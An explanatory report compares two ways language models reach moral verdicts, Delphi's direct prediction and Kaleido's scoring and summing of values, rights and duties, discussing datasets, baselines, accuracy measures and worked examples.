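# Scoring moral considerations or predicting the verdict directly: how the two compare in language models

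## Two ways to reach a moral verdict, and what counts as accuracy

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. Researchers test a model's moral judgment by giving it a short description of an act and asking whether the act is acceptable. The final judgment is the *verdict*, and most tests allow only two or three verdicts, such as acceptable, neutral and wrong.

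A model can reach a verdict in two ways. In *direct prediction*, or end-to-end prediction, it goes from the description to the verdict with no separately scored steps. A *decomposed pipeline* lists the considerations at stake, scores each one, then combines the scores. A *consideration* is anything that counts for or against an act, such as a value, a right, a duty, a principle or a morally relevant fact. The pipeline resembles W. D. Ross's account of moral judgment. Ross argued in 1930 that duties such as keeping a promise are not absolute, and that a person whose duties conflict has to work out which is more binding. Even if Ross was right about people, a program that works this way may not predict their judgments better.

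### One white lie, two routes

Suppose someone lies to protect a friend's feelings. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) discusses nearly the same case. The paper's model, Delphi, predicts verdicts directly. A user types in an act and gets back a phrase such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". For the white lie, a model of this kind might output only "wrong". The network may well represent honesty and kindness internally to some degree, but nobody can see a score for either or adjust one without changing the other.

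Jiang and colleagues use the lie to explain why they did not build their system on rules. Two norms apply, "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones", and there may be no conclusive way to resolve the conflict. A model can learn from many judged examples without anyone writing down which norm takes priority, but a pipeline needs a similar instruction in its rule for combining scores.

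*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the white lie to illustrate the separate tasks of its model Kaleido, which scores values, rights and duties. *Generation* produces the list of considerations, here honesty and the friend's well-being. *Relevance* is how much a consideration bears on the case, measured by the *relevance score*. Honesty is relevant to the lie, for example, but economic well-being is not. *Valence* is whether a consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. Honesty opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being supports it. Kaleido can also write a sentence explaining why honesty matters here, but this after-the-fact rationale is not used in the calculation.

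The last step is *aggregation*, which combines the scores into one verdict using an *aggregation rule*. A common rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each consideration's relevance by its valence and adds the products. In an invented example, valence runs from −1 (opposes) to +1 (supports). Honesty has relevance 0.9 and valence −0.8, for a product of −0.72. The friend's well-being has relevance 0.8 and valence +0.7, for a product of +0.56. The sum is −0.16, so the lie is judged wrong by a narrow margin. If honesty's relevance were 0.6, the sum would be +0.08 and the lie would be judged acceptable.

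Scoring considerations is attractive because a reader can see which ones decided the verdict. But the example shows its weaknesses. If generation misses the friend's well-being, no later stage can add it. An error in any score carries over into the total. A plain sum also assumes that each consideration contributes the same amount regardless of which others are in the list.

### Agreement with whom?

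In this literature, a verdict is "accurate" if it matches the label that human annotators gave the case, whether or not that label is morally correct. A system could therefore score 100% by reproducing every prejudice of its annotators. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matches the labels of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) on 92.8% of cases it had not seen in training. Those crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and based in the United States, and the researchers released the judgments without endorsing them as correct. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the aim as a descriptive model of moral common sense and leaves any step from what people judge to what people ought to do for further argument.

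A model's accuracy score depends on who labeled the test cases. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, then had Indian annotators judge the test cases for everyday morality. The Indian annotators scored 93.9%. The gap presumably reflects a mixture of cultural difference and ordinary slips, rather than mistakes about ethics in 6% of cases. One of the language models in the same paper scored 90.4% on those cases, within four points of the Indian annotators. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese dataset with the same categories, and a model that does well on the English labels might not do equally well on the Japanese ones.

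### The datasets that recur

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and exemptions from them), utilitarianism (which of two situations is more pleasant) and commonsense morality. The commonsense part asks whether a first-person narrator did something they clearly should not have done. It has two labels, so a forgivable white lie would get the same label as a harmless act like watering the plants.

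Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, asked crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about everyday situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The collection has 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations and covers the norms of English-speaking North America. Workers also rated how good or bad the action in each rule is and estimated what portion of people would agree with the rule. Rules for the same situation can support different verdicts. For example, the rules for punching a friend who stole from the narrator include both that injuring a person is unacceptable and that it is OK to want revenge. Much of the dataset is therefore closer to a list of judged considerations than to a list of verdicts on whole cases, which matters when it is used to test verdicts.

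Moral Stories consists of short narratives that place an act in a context. Social Bias Frames, which some papers call the Social Bias Inference Corpus, covers social biases such as racism and sexism. Jiang and colleagues merged these two with Social Chemistry and the commonsense part of ETHICS to create the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million judgments behind Delphi. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. An average over the whole bank therefore mostly reflects performance on Social Chemistry, unless the testers reweight the parts.

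*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,000 real anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote for one of five answers: the writer is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or there is too little information. The dataset includes the votes, about 625,000 in total, so it records how divided readers were. A second part has 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions, with crowdworkers' judgments of which action in each pair is less ethical.

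### Reading a percentage

A raw accuracy means little until one knows what a lazy system would score. The *majority-class baseline* is the accuracy of a system that ignores the case and always gives the commonest label. Sorensen and colleagues report it, in per cent, for the four parts of the Norm Bank:

| Dataset | Labels | Random guessing | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 3 | 33.3 | 63.1 |
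| Social Chemistry | 3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| ETHICS (commonsense) | 2 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Moral Stories | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A system with 64% accuracy would beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label, by one point on Social Bias Frames and by 14 points on Moral Stories. The number of labels alone doesn't predict this margin. Social Bias Frames has three labels but the highest majority baseline of the four datasets, because one of its labels is so common.

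The number of labels also matters in another way, particularly for pipelines. The white lie above had a total of −0.16. With two labels, it has to count as wrong. With three, someone must decide how wide the neutral band is, and if it runs from −0.2 to +0.2, the lie is neutral. The considerations and their scores are the same in both cases, yet one verdict may match the annotators' and the other may not. Researchers can deal with this by *label calibration*, which means fitting a small model that maps the system's raw scores onto the dataset's labels. This is sensible, but the fitting uses labelled examples from the dataset. A *zero-shot* system does a task without training on its labels or seeing worked examples in the prompt, so a calibrated system is no longer strictly zero-shot.

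The unit of scoring can also mislead. In the justice part of ETHICS, examples come in groups of four, and a model gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly, so random guessing succeeds 6.3% of the time. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 59.9% on justice and 85.1% on commonsense morality. Most of this apparent weakness in justice comes from the grouping, since 59.9% on groups of four would correspond to about 88% on single examples if the model's errors were independent.

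Accuracy also depends on the choice of cases. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they discarded those on which annotators disagreed. They kept a long Reddit story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. They also made a Hard Test, filtered to reduce superficial cues to the right answer. The model RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test but 63.4% on the hard one.

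Where people do disagree, even a perfect predictor can score below 100%. The anecdotes in Scruples have a median of eight votes each, and the label is whichever answer got the most. Suppose 55% of the community would blame an anecdote's author and 45% the other party. Most of a random eight voters will blame the other party about one time in four, and a system that correctly predicts the community's view is then marked wrong.

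Lourie and colleagues estimate how much this lowers the achievable score. They calculate the score of a hypothetical oracle that knows the true split of opinion on every case but not the particular votes. Their measure is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. On the anecdotes, the oracle would score 0.707 out of 1, compared with 0.490 for the human benchmark, 0.305 for the best language model and 0.161 for a baseline using only label frequencies. On the pairs of short actions, the oracle would score 0.846, compared with 0.804 for the human benchmark and 0.783 for the best model.

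A score of 0.7 would therefore be close to perfect on the anecdotes but mediocre on the pairs. Lourie and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty of the anecdotes comes from having to understand complicated stories, since the same kinds of model did fairly well on simple actions. If they are right, decomposing the verdict into a list of values will not help much when the model gets wrong who did what to whom.

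The direct predictors of that period were also poor at identifying contested cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 commonsense cases on which voters had split, and checked whether their models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. Given one contested and one clear case picked at random, the three models they tested were less certain about the contested one between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

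### Four things that can differ between two systems

When a pipeline and a direct predictor get different scores on the same dataset, the difference can come from the supervision, the base model, the amount of computation per case, or the intermediate structure.

*Supervision* means the human-labelled examples on which developers trained or fitted a system. It can affect accuracy more than model size does. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the small model BERT-base scored 86.5% after training on the dataset's own labels, while the much larger GPT-3, with only a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.3%. Both models predict the verdict directly, so decomposition can't explain the 13-point gap. On the Hard Test the order reverses, with 48.7% for BERT-base and 66.0% for GPT-3, so part of the benefit of supervision may be familiarity with the patterns of one dataset.

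The *base model* is the general language model that a system starts from. RoBERTa-large was trained on roughly ten times as much general text as BERT-large. After both models were trained on the same ETHICS examples, RoBERTa-large averaged 68.0% over the five parts of ETHICS, compared with 56.1% for BERT-large.

*Inference computation* is the work a system does on each case after training, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or in calls to the model. A direct predictor can answer in one short call. A pipeline that lists ten considerations and scores each separately for relevance and valence makes twenty further calls. Any twenty further calls might have helped, for instance if the model had used them to write out its thoughts at length or to answer repeatedly and take a vote. A comparison is *compute-matched* if both systems use the same amount of inference computation,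 as they do in a few experiments.

*Intermediate structure* is the list of considerations, their scores and the aggregation rule. Only a difference that comes from this structure is an effect of decomposition itself. An experimenter could isolate this effect by giving two systems the same base model, labelled examples and amount of computation, and letting only one work through considerations. An easier check is an *ablation*, which removes or scrambles one part of a system to find out what it contributed. For example, one could shuffle the relevance scores among the considerations, so that honesty gets the score for economic well-being. If accuracy does not change, the scores were not contributing to it.

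This report interprets the experiments below in light of these four factors, because few conclusions follow from a difference in scores alone. Kaleido and Delphi, for example, differ in all four. Delphi starts from a model with 11 billion parameters and trains on the Norm Bank's human labels, while the standard Kaleido starts from one with 3 billion and trains on considerations that GPT-4 wrote.

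## Delphi: a model trained to predict the verdict directly

Much of what follows uses Delphi's scores for comparison, because researchers have compared Kaleido with Delphi and extended Delphi with explicit principles. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021 with a preprint and a public website. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) recount that users began posting flawed answers almost immediately. Delphi's developers then stated clearly on the site that it was only a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop racist and sexist judgments. The peer-reviewed account, which adds comparisons with newer models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

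### How the team built it

Delphi was trained in three stages. The first produced T5-11B, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The second trained T5-11B further on questions about everyday physical and social situations, producing UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, a model can't judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless it knows that the child could get a shock. In the third stage, they trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank.

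Delphi has two modes. In free-form mode, the user describes an act, and Delphi outputs one of three labels (positive, neutral or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". In yes/no mode, the user enters a moral claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi outputs agreement or disagreement, along with a phrase such as "no, women can".

About 1.2 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgments are free-form and 478,000 are yes/no. These training items come from a much smaller number of separate human decisions. In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues show how they made several items from one. One item from Moral Stories says that Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. A second version adds that he failed a big test and is frustrated, a third adds that he wants to release his frustration physically, and each of the three also appears as a question. If every act in Moral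 Stories appears in all six versions, its 144,000 items come from 24,000 acts. For the yes/no items, software reversed rules from Social Chemistry. For example, it changed "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with "no, it's ok" as the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues had a philosophical reason for training Delphi on examples. In 1951 John Rawls proposed that a philosopher could present many people with moral cases and look for patterns in their judgments. The team sees Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure, and they wanted to avoid choosing the principles themselves. But Rawls also expected the philosopher to write the patterns down as general principles and apply them to new cases. Delphi judges new cases without stating principles, and whatever patterns it has found remain in the network's parameters,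 where nobody can read them as principles.

### What the 92.8% measures

Delphi's 92.8% measures how often crowdworkers found its answers plausible. This is a looser test than agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, which is how Jiang and colleagues summarize the figure. Three crowdworkers rated each of Delphi's written answers to a sample of 1,000 examples, and the majority decided. Free-form answers passed 91.2% of the time and yes/no answers 94.3%, and 92.8% is the average of the two.

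Three-way label accuracy is stricter, because the model's label has to match the one in the dataset. Delphi scores 80.4% on this measure. The preprint by Jiang and colleagues gives the following scores, in per cent:

| System | Free-form, three labels | Free-form, two labels | Yes/no labels | Answers rated plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples in prompt | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
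| GPT-3, 3 examples in prompt | 50.0 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 | – |
| Majority class | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 | – |

The two-label column merges "positive" and "neutral" because the team considers the boundary between them often arbitrary. Eating apples is good, for instance, but has so little moral weight that "neutral" seems equally right. Merging the labels raises Delphi's score by 13 points, so about two thirds of its errors on three labels are confusions between positive and neutral. Delphi mistakes an acceptable act for a wrong one, or the reverse, in 6.5% of cases. A system that outputs the same three labels should be compared with Delphi's three-label score of about 80%.

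The choice of measure affects GPT-3 even more. With 30 examples in its prompt, its three-way labels match the dataset only half the time, yet crowdworkers accepted 83.9% of its free-form answers. Delphi leads by 30 points on three-way labels but by 7 points on the ratings of free-form answers. Delphi presumably learned, in part, where the Norm Bank's annotators draw the line between good and neutral, which helps it match labels but is little evidence of moral understanding.

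Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for zero-shot GPT-3, but the GPT-3 figure comes from yet another measure. The team computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each label as a continuation of the description and took the most probable label, so nobody rated written answers. The 60.2% is the average of 52.3% on two free-form labels and 68.1% on yes/no labels. Delphi averages about 96% on the same two sets of labels, so comparing 92.8% with 60.2% understates its lead.

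The 2025 paper adds zero-shot scores of 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Both are below the 82.8% that the older GPT-3 reaches with 30 examples. GPT-3 probably scores higher because the examples show it what kind of answer the Norm Bank expects, not because it understands everyday morality better, and GPT-4 would probably have improved with them too. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the results that general training and alignment are not enough to predict human moral judgment fully. That may be right, but the comparison is very uneven, because Delphi was trained on 1.4 million examples from the same source and the zero-shot models were given none. The comparison also includes no model newer than GPT-4, so it doesn't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 would do.

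### How much the labels contribute

Delphi gets most of its accuracy from a small fraction of its labels. In a test on T5-large, a smaller relative of T5-11B, the model reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, compared with 93.2% on the full set. The base model may have already learned a lot about social norms from ordinary text, so that a small sample was enough to teach it the format. Many Norm Bank items may also be easy or similar to one another.

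The kind of training example matters as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues separated simple acts, such as "ignoring", from acts with context, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours", by searching for prepositions, conjunctions and some adverbs, a crude but workable method. Training on all the simple acts, about 7% of the data, gave 87.1%. Training on a random 1% of the data, which mixed simple acts with contextual ones, gave 89.7%. A direct predictor appears to learn how context changes a verdict mainly from seeing verdicts on acts with context.

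The other ingredients contribute less. Removing the UNICORN stage lowers accuracy on two free-form labels from 93.5% to 93.3%. Starting from T5-large instead of the 11-billion-parameter model gives 91.5%.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues isolates the effect of the Norm Bank more cleanly. They trained Delphi, UNICORN and T5-11B on 100 examples from each of the five parts of ETHICS. The three models have the same architecture and size, and do the same amount of computation per case. Delphi differs from UNICORN only in its training on the Norm Bank. On deontology, which is scored in groups of four like justice, Delphi scored 49.6%, UNICORN 24.7% and T5-11B 16.9%. On justice the scores were 55.6%, 47.6% and 33.9%. On utilitarianism Delphi scored 84.9%, slightly more than the better of the other two, T5-11B, at 82.8%. Delphi also scored highest on commonsense morality, but its training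 had already included the short cases from that part of ETHICS.

Training on verdicts can therefore double accuracy on a related task without any intermediate structure.

### Killing a bear, with and without a reason

Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. A decomposed pipeline would have to list the child's life in one case and the child's pleasure in the other, then give them very different weights against the bear's life. Delphi gets all three right without separate components for listing and weighing. It also handles changes in wording that require physical or social knowledge, labeling throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

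To test this ability, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple acts and adding or changing context. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with 3 examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30, and they report that it tended to stick to its default verdict as the context became more complicated. Both models disapprove of mowing the lawn late at night, but only Delphi changes its verdict when "if you live in the middle of nowhere" is added. They report a 16-point lead for Delphi, but that is over GPT-3 with 30 examples, and the lead over the better 3-example version is 13 points.

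Jiang and colleagues also tested whether added context changes Delphi's verdicts the way it changes people's. The direction of the change matched human judgments in every case, and both direction and size matched in 74.5%. Accuracy was lower than agreement on direction, at 88.7%, presumably because a verdict can shift in the right direction and still be wrong. These are good results for a system that never states a reason, but the team wrote the cases itself, and 259 is a small number given the range of things people do.

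The bear examples don't establish that Delphi weighs considerations, even though its answers look like weighing. Delphi also labels "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay, which suggests a simpler mechanism. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards contexts that usually accompany good actions, which can flip the verdict on a terrible act. "To save a child" also usually accompanies good actions, so the correct verdict on the bear and the absurd one on genocide could both result from a shift towards approval when the added phrase sounds positive. "To please a child" sounds positive too, but Delphi still answers "wrong", which is evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. The network may represent the stakes in some cases and rely on the tone of the words in others.

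If a pipeline made this mistake, a reader could lower the score it gave to job creation. The usual fix for Delphi is more training examples, although the team also tried adding explicit principles in a system called Delphi Hybrid.

### Other failures

Some of Delphi's answers change for no good reason. It labels practicing the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Torturing a cat is cruel in its judgment if done "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it". It correctly labels killing a cute bear wrong, but its answer changes if the bear is "ugly". Delphi also handles idioms inconsistently. It correctly labels riding on someone's coattails wrong but acceptable "while you learn the ropes", yet it labels telling someone to "break a leg" rude.

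To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error, and Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The error rate was 6.1% for identities based on socioeconomic status, such as poor and homeless people, and 3.0% for continents of origin, but zero for gender and sexual orientation.

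When the team changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, and in many places poor people can't exercise these rights. The team interprets this to mean that Delphi partly distinguishes how the world is from how people want it to be. Some errors remained even with "should", for example about homeless people and people from North Korea. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may be failures to understand the sentence, which their test can't separate from prejudice.

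Delphi's coverage of other cultures is patchy. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which the researchers accept as correct, but it wrongly labels the same greeting okay in Qatar. It also calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. A pipeline would make the same error if its list of considerations left out the local custom.

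### Delphi+: correcting the model with more labels

To fix flaws in Delphi, the team selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into its public website, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. Jiang and colleagues say the queries also covered trade-offs that are rare in the Norm Bank, such as mass genocide for the greater good. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Where annotators disagreed, the team kept their different answers. This produced about 200,000 new question-and-answer pairs. The team then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the new pairs.

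Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, about half of Delphi's rate. For socioeconomic identities the rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%. For religion it rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, a difference of very few statements. On the Norm Bank, Delphi+ did about as well as Delphi, scoring 80.2% on three labels. So well-chosen examples can reduce a known bias without changing how the model reaches a verdict. However, someone must notice the bias first, and the new labels still reflect the judgment of whoever supplies them.

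### The moral theory implicit in its answers

A direct predictor has no stated principles, but researchers can still look for a pattern in its verdicts. Fraser and colleagues did this by rewriting psychological questionnaires as prompts for Delphi. They tested version 1.0.4 through the public website, so their findings probably apply to Delphi+ more than to the original model.

On a questionnaire that measures how much a person's moral judgments depend on autonomy, community and divinity (religious and purity rules), Delphi's answers put autonomy first. On a second questionnaire, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. A third measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, but with no statement that a greater good can justify harming someone.

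According to Fraser and colleagues, this profile resembles the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the same kind of people who supplied most of the labels. They attribute the lack of other views to combining several annotators' answers into a single label. On abortion, an early version of Delphi answered "it's murder" and version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable". Neither answer reflects the split in a country where 59% of people polled in 2021 wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% did not.

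On part of one questionnaire, Delphi's answers agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers had to rank the values by how consistently the answers rejected milder forms of disagreement. The questionnaire scores also depended heavily on wording. The claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10 for agreement across its rephrasings, while the nearly equivalent claim about scripture scored 10.

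Fraser and colleagues then used the profile to predict Delphi's verdicts on short stories from psychology experiments. Since Delphi had rejected harm for a greater good, they expected it to oppose diverting a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but it answered "it's ok". It opposed pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and it rejected all eight other sacrifices they tried. They also expected Delphi to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, because people who emphasize autonomy usually do. It labelled the acts in all five of these stories as wrong, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it.

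Delphi also labelled 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. This is partly by design, because Jiang and colleagues reject a sharp line between moral and social norms and trained Delphi on both. But the failed predictions about the trolley and the dog suggest a more general problem. A pipeline that used Delphi's questionnaire scores as weights would have mispredicted some of Delphi's own verdicts.

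## Kaleido: scoring values, rights and duties and adding them up

Kaleido is a decomposed pipeline with published scores on all four datasets in the Norm Bank, so its verdicts can be compared with Delphi's. Several of Delphi's developers also worked on it. Sorensen and colleagues mainly wanted to model the different considerations that people might bring to the same act, and they present the verdict as an easy extension of that work. Kaleido's accuracy scores therefore come from a system that nobody optimized for verdicts.

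### Considerations written by GPT-4

Training Kaleido required many acts with considerations attached. The acts came from Delphi's public website, where users had submitted about 1.3 million queries. Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to discard entries that weren't acts or weren't about morality, and they limited toxic and sexually explicit entries to about 5%. This left 31,000 situations, whose subjects reflect what visitors to the site chose to ask about. The largest cluster has 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and another 68 situations are about killing a bear.

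They then asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation. Their prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims that individuals have against others, and duties as obligations that hold whether or not a person wants to fulfil them. For each item, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and stated whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. For example, for driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital, GPT-4 listed eight items, including her right to healthcare in support and other people's right to safety in opposition. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80 to generate.

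Kaleido therefore learns from GPT-4's opinions about what matters, and the team checked these opinions in two ways. In one study, three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the valences. The workers could also add anything GPT-4 had missed, and did so 0.35% of the time.

The other study recruited 613 Americans from varied backgrounds and asked whether they personally agreed with the considerations for 100 situations. They agreed with 81% of them, and 30% of the time they said a perspective was missing. The two studies asked different questions, since a person can find a consideration reasonable without agreeing with it. Still, I would not read the 0.35% as evidence that the lists are nearly complete, because thinking of a missing value takes effort and workers checking a long form have little reason to try. The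 30% is probably too high, because many respondents wrote only "yes" or something that isn't a consideration, such as "do what is correct".

The team found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. Responses still differed on some individual items. For example, 16 of 17 liberals agreed that the duty to protect life is relevant to feeding or sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives.

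### Training for four tasks

Sorensen and colleagues turned ValuePrism into 874,000 training examples for four tasks: generation, relevance, valence and explanation. They trained a single model on all four tasks, starting from Flan-T5, a Google language model tuned to follow instructions. Training took 19 hours on two graphics processors.

For three of the tasks, the right answer is what GPT-4 wrote. Relevance was harder because the model also needed examples of irrelevant considerations, and GPT-4 had listed only relevant ones. The team took the irrelevant examples from other situations. For instance, punctuality was used as an example of an irrelevant value for making a dinner that only the cook likes.

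Because of this choice, Kaleido learns to estimate whether a consideration comes from GPT-4's list for this act or its list for another act, not how much the consideration should weigh. Yet the later sum uses this relevance score as a weight, and a trivial point that GPT-4 nearly always mentions could score as high as a grave one.

Kaleido answers in words, but its scores are the probabilities it gives to the possible words. The relevance score is the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". The valence score is a set of three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either", which add up to 1. GPT-4 had supplied only labels, so the smaller model's scores are more detailed. Learning the tasks together also helped Kaleido predict valence. It matches GPT-4's label in 80.8% of test cases, compared with 77.2% for a model trained on valence alone.

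### From a hundred candidates to a short list

Given a new act, Kaleido first generates 100 candidate considerations using beam search, which builds outputs word by word and keeps the most probable ones. It then ranks the candidates by relevance and works down the list, keeping each one whose relevance exceeds a threshold and that isn't too similar to one already kept. Two candidates are too similar if they share too many words or if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, are too close. The team tuned the thresholds so that the final lists would resemble GPT-4's. The final lists contain about eight considerations on average.

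The similarity check has a gap that matters once the scores are added. It compares values only with other values, rights with rights and duties with duties, so the same idea can enter the list up to three times. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists one consideration in support (efficiency), one that could go either way (freedom of movement) and six in opposition:

- safety
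- the right to safety
- the right to life and physical integrity
- rule-following
- law-abiding behavior
- the duty to follow traffic laws

These six considerations cover only two worries, danger and the law, and driving at the speed limit is legal anyway. Adding up the scores counts all six, whereas a person reading the list can discount the repetition.

Listing the same consideration twice can also favour an act. For high-fiving someone because their dog passed away, the list includes compassion as both a value and a duty, and both support the act.

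### The formula, with a worked example

Sorensen and colleagues write the sum as

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the act and *v* runs over the considerations on the list. R(v|a) is the relevance of a consideration given the act, and V(v|a) is its valence, spread over support, oppose and either. This gives a total for each of the three, and the largest determines the verdict, with "either" standing in for a neutral label. Where a dataset has no neutral label, the researchers set "either" to zero.

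The numbers in the following example are invented. Kaleido lists three considerations for telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings:

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence (support, oppose, either) | Adds to support | Adds to oppose | Adds to either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.765 | 0.090 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.680 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
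| Trust | 0.6 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.480 | 0.090 |
| Total | | | 0.755 | 1.285 | 0.260 |

Total opposition is clearly higher than total support, so the verdict is that the lie is wrong. Now suppose the list also includes kindness, with relevance 0.7 and valence (0.85, 0.05, 0.10). Kindness adds 0.595 to support and 0.035 to opposition. The totals become 1.350 for support and 1.320 for opposition, so the verdict changes to acceptable.

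When scores are added up, the verdict depends as much on which items are listed as on their scores. Here the original scores stayed the same, and the verdict flipped because a fourth item was added. That item arguably repeats the friend's well-being, and whether it is included depends on the similarity threshold, which the team tuned to imitate GPT-4's lists rather than to get verdicts right. On the other side, trust also overlaps with honesty. Without trust, the original totals would be 0.725 for support and 0.805 for opposition, which is nearly a tie.

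### Scores that change with the situation

Kaleido recalculates relevance and valence for each act, which makes it much less crude than a fixed table of values and weights. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate this with "Leticia kisses Marco" and two variants, one adding that Marco hasn't agreed to the kiss and the other that he is ill. Affection and consent are relevant in all three. Consent opposes the kiss when Marco hasn't agreed, but could support or oppose it in the other two cases because the descriptions leave out whether he agreed. Health has little relevance unless Marco is ill, in which case it counts against the kiss.

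The researchers say that they didn't cherry-pick this example and that other variations behaved similarly, but they offer it as an illustration, not a measurement. It still shows how Kaleido's design differs from Delphi's. Delphi also responds to added context but gives only a new verdict, while Kaleido's scores show which consideration changed.

*BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives, also labels parts of a story as favourable or unfavourable to the person who posted it. But each label is based on what a judge would think after hearing only that part, so a story that ends badly for the poster can still contain neutral parts, such as details of the setting. Kaleido bases every score on the whole description of the act, so consent can count differently in two descriptions of a kiss. The other considerations on the list don't affect the score,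 so honesty scores the same whether or not the friend's well-being is also listed.

### The head-to-head with Delphi

Sorensen and colleagues tested the sum on the moral acceptability part of the Norm Bank. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The calibrated column shows the result after label calibration.

| Dataset | Majority class | Kaleido | Kaleido, calibrated | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
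| Social Bias Frames (3 labels) | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense (2 labels) | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories (2 labels) | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (3 labels) | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

Delphi outscores Kaleido on all four datasets, by 8 to 30 points before calibration. Its lead depends heavily on the number of labels. On the two datasets with two labels, Kaleido beats the majority baseline, which ignores the case, by about 25 points and closes at least two thirds of the gap between that baseline and Delphi. On the two with three labels, Kaleido barely beats the baseline.

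The neutral label is the likely cause. Kaleido's "either" means that a consideration could support or oppose the act depending on context, while an annotator's "neutral" often means that the act has little moral significance, like eating an apple. The sum treats these two meanings as the same. An act with strong considerations on both sides also won't be scored as neutral, because the points go to support and oppose and leave "either" with a small total.

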